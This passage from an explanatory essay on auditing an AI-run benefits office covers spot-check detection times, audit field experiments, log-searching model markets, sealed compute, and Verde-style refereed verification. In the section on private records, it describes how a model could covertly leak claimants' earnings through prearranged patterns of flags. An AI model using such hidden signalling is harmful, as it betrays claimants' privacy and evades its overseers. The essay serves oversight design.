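| 0.1% | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 0.01% | 10 years | 1 year |

The average number of people harmed before a spot check finds an error does not depend on how common the error is. With 1,000 checks, each wrong decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, so on average about 1,000 people receive a wrong decision by the time the office finds the first. That takes days if the error is common and years if it is rare. With 10,000 checks, the average is about 100 people.

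These times assume that jurors decide each claim as soon as the office selects it, but official checks are slower. For its 2026 estimates, DWP reviewed 13,043 randomly selected claims, or about 0.05% of those in payment for the benefits it measured, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). DWP usually publishes the results about seven months after the main period they cover, because interviews and follow-up take four to five months and analysis takes about two more. An office should therefore investigate each error when a reviewer finds it instead of waiting for the yearly figure.

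Complaints may reveal an error sooner. Suppose all 1,000 wrong decisions are refusals. If 12% of the people refused appealed, as with the American insurers described earlier, the office would receive an appeal about every three days. At 0.2%, the rate alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it would receive two a year, still more than the one error 1,000 random checks would find. The office would still need random checks to find wrongly granted claims.

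A log doesn't speed up detection if nobody reads it. Nian and colleagues measure the time from a violation to its finding, which they call audit detection latency, but none of their five conditions for an auditable system requires this time to be short. An office could meet all five and still take a year to notice the fault. The log detects errors sooner than the market if a rule or an AI reader can recognise them. For other errors that claimants don't report, the market's random checks are faster than an unread log.

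### Explaining the error and putting it right

Once somebody has found a wrong decision, a reviewer can explain it much faster with the log. She can compare the search with its result in minutes, or in an hour if she reads the whole file. In a market without a log, an investigator would have to start from the documents and might never find out whose earnings the models saw.

Official procedures add weeks even when the records are good. The Independent Case Examiner, who looks into complaints about the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), aims to resolve a complaint within 8 weeks of accepting it. If the complaint needs an investigation, the examiner aims to report within 20 weeks of starting one. In the year to March 2026, the examiner met the 8-week target 99% of the time. A log would shorten the search for facts, but claimants would still need time to reply and officials would still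 need time to agree on compensation.

Correcting the error means fixing the woman's claim, finding everyone else affected, and preventing a repeat. With a log, the office can search a year of stored results for tax records whose national insurance number doesn't match the claimant's. That could identify every affected person in a day. The office can then repair the search tool and add the rule that the two numbers must match to a system like Aegis, which would apply it to the next claim.

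The market can be faster than a log when the fault is inside a model and common enough to affect its score. If one model often misreads rent agreements, the office can give it less weight after the next round of checks without knowing why it fails. With a log, the office would know which claims went wrong but might have to wait months for the developer to improve the model. However, changing the weights does not help people the office has already refused.

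The market also would not correct a fault as rare as the one in March. If a model gets 0.1% of claims wrong because it confuses names, it loses an average of one match in 1,000 checks, so a rival that never confuses names could easily score lower by chance.

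## Using records and random checks together

The benefits office could keep a full log and have people check a random sample of claims. It should pay for both if each makes the other more effective, but it can spend less on one if good records make checks less necessary. The best evidence comes from three field experiments in government, none of which involved AI.

### Danish taxpayers

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it told randomly chosen people from both halves that their chance of an audit was 0%, 50% or 100%.

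For most income, the authority also gets a report from somebody else, such as an employer or a bank. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the American research bureau NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, gives evasion rates of 0.2% to 0.9% for this income and about 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income accounted for about 5% of all income but 87% of the evasion that auditors found, so people were over 100 times as likely to hide a krone of it as a krone of other income.

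Audits led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, and so did warnings of an audit. Checks therefore worked where the records were weak. But the researchers could not assign kinds of income at random, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors also probably missed some evasion, mostly where they had no second report to compare, so the true gap in evasion between self-reported income and income with a second report may be wider.

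### Chilean firms

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studied value-added tax in Chile, where each firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its costs. A firm that buys supplies wants a receipt so it can deduct the cost. The seller then has to worry that an auditor will compare the two firms' books. A consumer has no reason to ask for a receipt, so a shop can leave the sale out of its books.

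The tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 other firms got no letter. The median tax payment among firms that got the main mailing rose by about 12% and took about 15 months to fall back to the level of the firms without letters. A similar letter about the authority's website had no clear effect, so the threat of an audit caused the increase.

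Pomeranz then looked at firms that sold to both consumers and other firms.

| What the firm declared | Does another firm record it? | Rise in the share of firms declaring more than a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | No | 1.33 percentage points |
| Sales to other firms | Yes | 0.12 points |
| Costs | Yes | 0.16 points |

The last two increases are too small to distinguish from chance. Sales to other firms leave receipts, which make evasion easier to prove, so a firm that underreported all its sales equally would be expected to correct its reports of these sales most. Those reports barely changed, so the firms had probably been declaring these sales fairly honestly.

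A second experiment covered 5,600 very small firms that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority warned a random half of them about a coming audit. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27% of the firms, but their books identified 2,829 suppliers and customers. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier, while the likelihood for customers didn't change. A firm expecting an audit presumably insisted on proper receipts, which forced its suppliers to declare the sales.

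These firms were already subject to the same receipt rules, but they were mostly in remote areas and had little reason to expect an audit. Pomeranz concludes that records can replace some of the audit threat for a single firm, but that across a network of firms, records and audits make each other more effective.

### Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials told a random group of villages that an audit was certain. After construction, engineers dug samples out of the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and researchers asked about local prices and wages. The researchers used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village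 said it had spent.

On average, 27.7% of the money was missing in villages that were not certain to be audited, and 19.2% in villages that were. Estimates of the effect ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken settled on about 8. That was enough to make the audits cost-effective, according to the summary of an earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption*.

Olken also tested community monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where builders had to account for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but hardly changed the total amount missing. They reduced missing wages, which villagers would have collected themselves, but not missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of spending. Checking the materials would benefit the whole village,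 so each villager could leave it to the others.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money remained unexplained. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure, not proof of theft. Villages reported prices accurately but overstated quantities. An auditor can ask any supplier the price of sand, but the amount used is hard to measure once the sand is under the road. Officials facing an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

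### Why each needs the other

A random check deters cheating only if it is likely to expose the cheating, and exposure is more likely when the checker has a record made by somebody with no interest in falsifying it. The chance of a check also gives people a reason to keep accurate records themselves.

The caseworker could earn a $500 bribe and would lose $50,000 if caught, so the office has to catch about 1% of such bribes to make them not worth taking. If the only record is the caseworker's own note, a check might expose the bribe 20% of the time, and the office would have to check 5% of claims, or 50,000 a year. If records from the tax authority and the bank raise the chance of exposure to 90%, about 11,000 checks are enough. At $350 per review, the better records save more than $13 million a year.

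Records can replace most of the checks, but they deter nobody unless someone compares them. Good records also make each remaining check more useful. Another 10,000 checks would raise the chance of catching a bribe by 0.2 percentage points with the poor record and by 0.9 points with the good one.

### From taxpayers to AI systems

The office can learn very little from the sizes of these effects, because its agent does not fear a fine. Deterrence works on the people around the agent, such as the caseworker who might take a bribe, the supplier who might switch to a cheaper model, and the manager who might skip a test. Nobody cheated in the woman's case. Expecting a check might still have led the manager to run the test on common names, but none of the experiments measured carelessness.

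The difference between self-reported income and income reported by others applies better to logs. A log written entirely by the office's software is like self-reported income, even if every entry has a valid hash. Records kept by the tax authority and the bank, and the claimant's copies of her documents, are like the reports from Danish employers and banks. Nobody outside the office normally has a record of approvals or of which automatic checks ran, so reviewers should spend more of their time on those.

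Outside records help less if the people who keep them conspire with the office. VoxDev, which summarises research on economic development, reports that firms find it harder to collude in hiding income when more employees and business partners know about it. An office and its supplier might agree on a false log, but they would have more trouble persuading the tax authority and the bank to falsify their records to match.

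An AI system's records are also easier to check than the Chilean firms' records were. Most of those firms kept handwritten books that the authority could see only during an audit, whereas software can compare every search in the office's log with the tax authority's list overnight. However, Chile's tax authority had a reputation for being effective and honest, and Pomeranz warns that a paper trail may work less well where people can bribe the auditor. Random assignment and repeated readings reduced that problem in Gujarat. She also warns that threatening letters will become less effective if no extra audits follow.

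### Log everything and examine a random sample

The simplest combination has four steps:

1. Each night, the office sends the root of that day's log to an outside audit body.
2. The audit body then draws claims at random from a list that the office doesn't control, such as a register of incoming applications.
3. The office hands over the log entries and keys for those claims.
4. A reviewer checks the entries against the root, compares them with the tax authority's and the bank's records, and decides each claim afresh.

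The benefits office has to send the root before the draw, or it could alter the selected entries before sending it. The outside list is necessary because a claim that was never logged can't be drawn from the log. In a similar safeguard, Chile's tax authority stamps and numbers receipts before firms use them, and firms must explain any missing numbers at an audit. The office could have the register assign a number to each application on arrival.

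The audit body also needs a rule for claims whose records the office can't produce. Suppose reviewers draw 1,000 claims, find 30 wrong, and get no records for another 20. The error rate in the sample is somewhere between 3% and 5%. The audit body should count the missing records as errors and use the 5% figure, because otherwise the office could lower its measured error rate by losing the records of its worst decisions.

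Unlike a log alone, this design gives a fair estimate of the error rate. It also lets the reviewer trace any error she finds, which she couldn't do from a market's scores. The design still misses most rare errors, and it fails if reviewers only check that the paperwork is complete. For example, a reviewer could confirm that every entry for the woman's claim was present and correctly signed without reading the name on the tax record.

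### Raise the chance of a check after an alert

Chile's tax authority compares tax returns with the outside records it has and writes to the taxpayers with the largest discrepancies, about 50,000 a year. It withholds their refunds until they explain or correct the difference.

The office could check one ordinary claim in 1,000 but half of the claims that set off an alert, for example because the payslips contradict the tax record. If a bribed caseworker's decision has a 60% chance of setting off an alert, the total chance of a check is about 30%. If a check always exposes the bribe, a penalty of about $1,200 would deter a $500 bribe. With only the ordinary chance of a check, the penalty would have to be about $500,000.

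The alerts must come from records that the caseworker can't edit. The office must also log each claim's chance of being checked, because it needs these chances to work out a fair error rate.

People who learn what sets off an alert can cheat in other ways, as the Indonesian officials did when they overstated quantities and hired relatives. Keeping the rules secret makes this harder, but then claimants can't find out whether the rules single them out unfairly. An outside body could inspect the rules in confidence. The office could also do the extra checks after paying the claim, so honest people don't have to wait for their money.

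### Pay competing models to search the logs

A model market can search logs for violations instead of deciding claims. Each competing model reads the logs, flags a claim, and names the rule violated and the entries that prove it. Jurors examine the flag, and the model's developer earns a reward if they uphold it or pays a charge if they reject it. This solves the problem that Olken found with the road materials, because somebody now earns money for checking.

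The size of the charge determines how many flags the jurors receive. With a reward of R and a charge of L, a developer gains on average from flagging a claim if the chance that jurors will uphold the flag is greater than

L / (R + L).

With a $90 reward for a correct flag and a $10 charge for a wrong one, a model gains on average by flagging any violation it rates as more than 10% likely. In the worst case, jurors would examine ten flags for each real violation. If three jurors spend an hour on each flag at $50 an hour, that costs $1,500 per violation. Increasing the charge to $90 raises the threshold to 50% and cuts the worst case to $300, but the models will then leave many suspected violations unflagged.

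One fault can also produce many flags. A developer whose model found the mix-up of names could flag 1,000 refusals and collect $90,000. The office should instead pay one larger reward for the fault and search the log for the other cases itself.

Competitors may make false accusations if they gain when a rival loses. Olckers and Walsh cite research in which employees graded co-workers lower when competing for promotion, and laboratory experiments in which people sabotaged one another's work to win a prize. One remedy is an impartial mechanism, in which nothing a competitor reports can change her chance of winning. If the models that decide claims also search the logs, the office could divide them into two groups with separate prizes and have each group search only the other group's decisions.

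Jurors also have to examine random claims that no model flagged, in case the models share a blind spot.

### Letting models read private records

As when models decide the claims, the office can't send developers a million people's files, and developers may refuse to hand over their models. Buterin has proposed putting the model and the private information together in a sealed environment, so that only the model's judgement comes out. The environment could be protected hardware, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, or a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without revealing it.

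Protected hardware is more practical for large models because it runs them closer to normal speed. But the office has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips, especially when they have physical access to the machine. Encryption removes the need to trust one manufacturer, but every calculation then takes far more computing, which matters when a large model has to read a million files.

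Neither method stops a model from leaking information through its answers. A dishonest developer could agree on a code in advance in which the flag on each of ten particular claims means yes or no. Ten answers can convey any number from 0 to 1,023, which is enough to reveal somebody's weekly earnings. The office can limit the number of flags, fix their format and delay their release, but a flag has to reveal something to be useful. Jurors must also see the relevant records before they can rule on a flag, so the office still needs a few people it trusts with private files.

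### Re-run only the first disputed step

The last design replaces the jury's judgement with a calculation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle a dispute between two firms that ran the same AI program and got different results. Several of the researchers work at Gensyn, which develops ways to run AI on other people's computers. Their method builds on refereed delegation, a 2013 technique in which a referee with little computing power finds the point where two calculations first differ.

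Verde focuses on training a model, which can take many thousands of steps, but it also works when a finished model answers a question. It has four stages:

1. Both firms run the program and send the referee a hash of the result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each firm sends hashes of its work at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which they diverge, and the firms re-run it with more frequent hashes until they reach a single step.
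3. Each firm lists the operations in that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
4. If the firms disagree about which operation to perform or what went into it, the referee can check the program's definition or the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about what came out, the referee re-runs that one operation.

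The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The firms don't have to repeat much either. If they divide the work into N intervals each time, they re-run at most this share of it:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

With 20 intervals this is about 5%, and with 100 it is about 1%. But more intervals require more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the saved copies grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

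The referee accepts the correct result if at least one firm is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most firms to be honest. If both firms give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. Two firms that rent computers from the same data centre might do this by accident.

Honest firms must also get exactly the same result, but rounding differences can make the same model give different answers. Arun and colleagues wrote software that does the additions in a fixed order on different chips. With it, a model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to answer, and a smaller one took 58% to 218% longer, depending on the chip. The software worked only when the whole program ran on a single chip. Even so, the total computing needed was less than ten times that of an ordinary run, while a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the program correctly takes at least 10,000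 times as much computing as running it.

Random checks make this cheaper. Suppose a model costs 10 cents per claim and its cost rises in proportion to the time it takes. Making every run reproducible would cost the office about $98,000 a year. Having a second firm repeat a random 1% of claims would add only about $2,000, and it would deter the supplier from secretly using a cheaper model, provided the supplier doesn't know which claims will be repeated. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes using Verde to verify the verdicts of AI judges, since a judge rented over the internet can change without notice. An office that lets an AI read its logs could verify the AI's output in the same way.

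Verde would not have helped in March, because both firms would have run the model correctly on the wrong person's earnings and agreed to refuse the claim. Verde also can't settle a disagreement between two different models, since the calculations of both may be correct.

The search for the first difference could still help compare the office's log with the tax authority's. If both keep a million searches in the same order and format, each can build a Merkle tree over them. If the roots differ, an auditor can compare the first halves, then keep halving the part that contains the first mismatch, and will reach it in about 20 comparisons. If an official had changed the earnings in the office's copy, the auditor would find the altered entry this way. If nobody had changed anything, both records would show the same search by name, and somebody would still have to notice whose earnings it returned.
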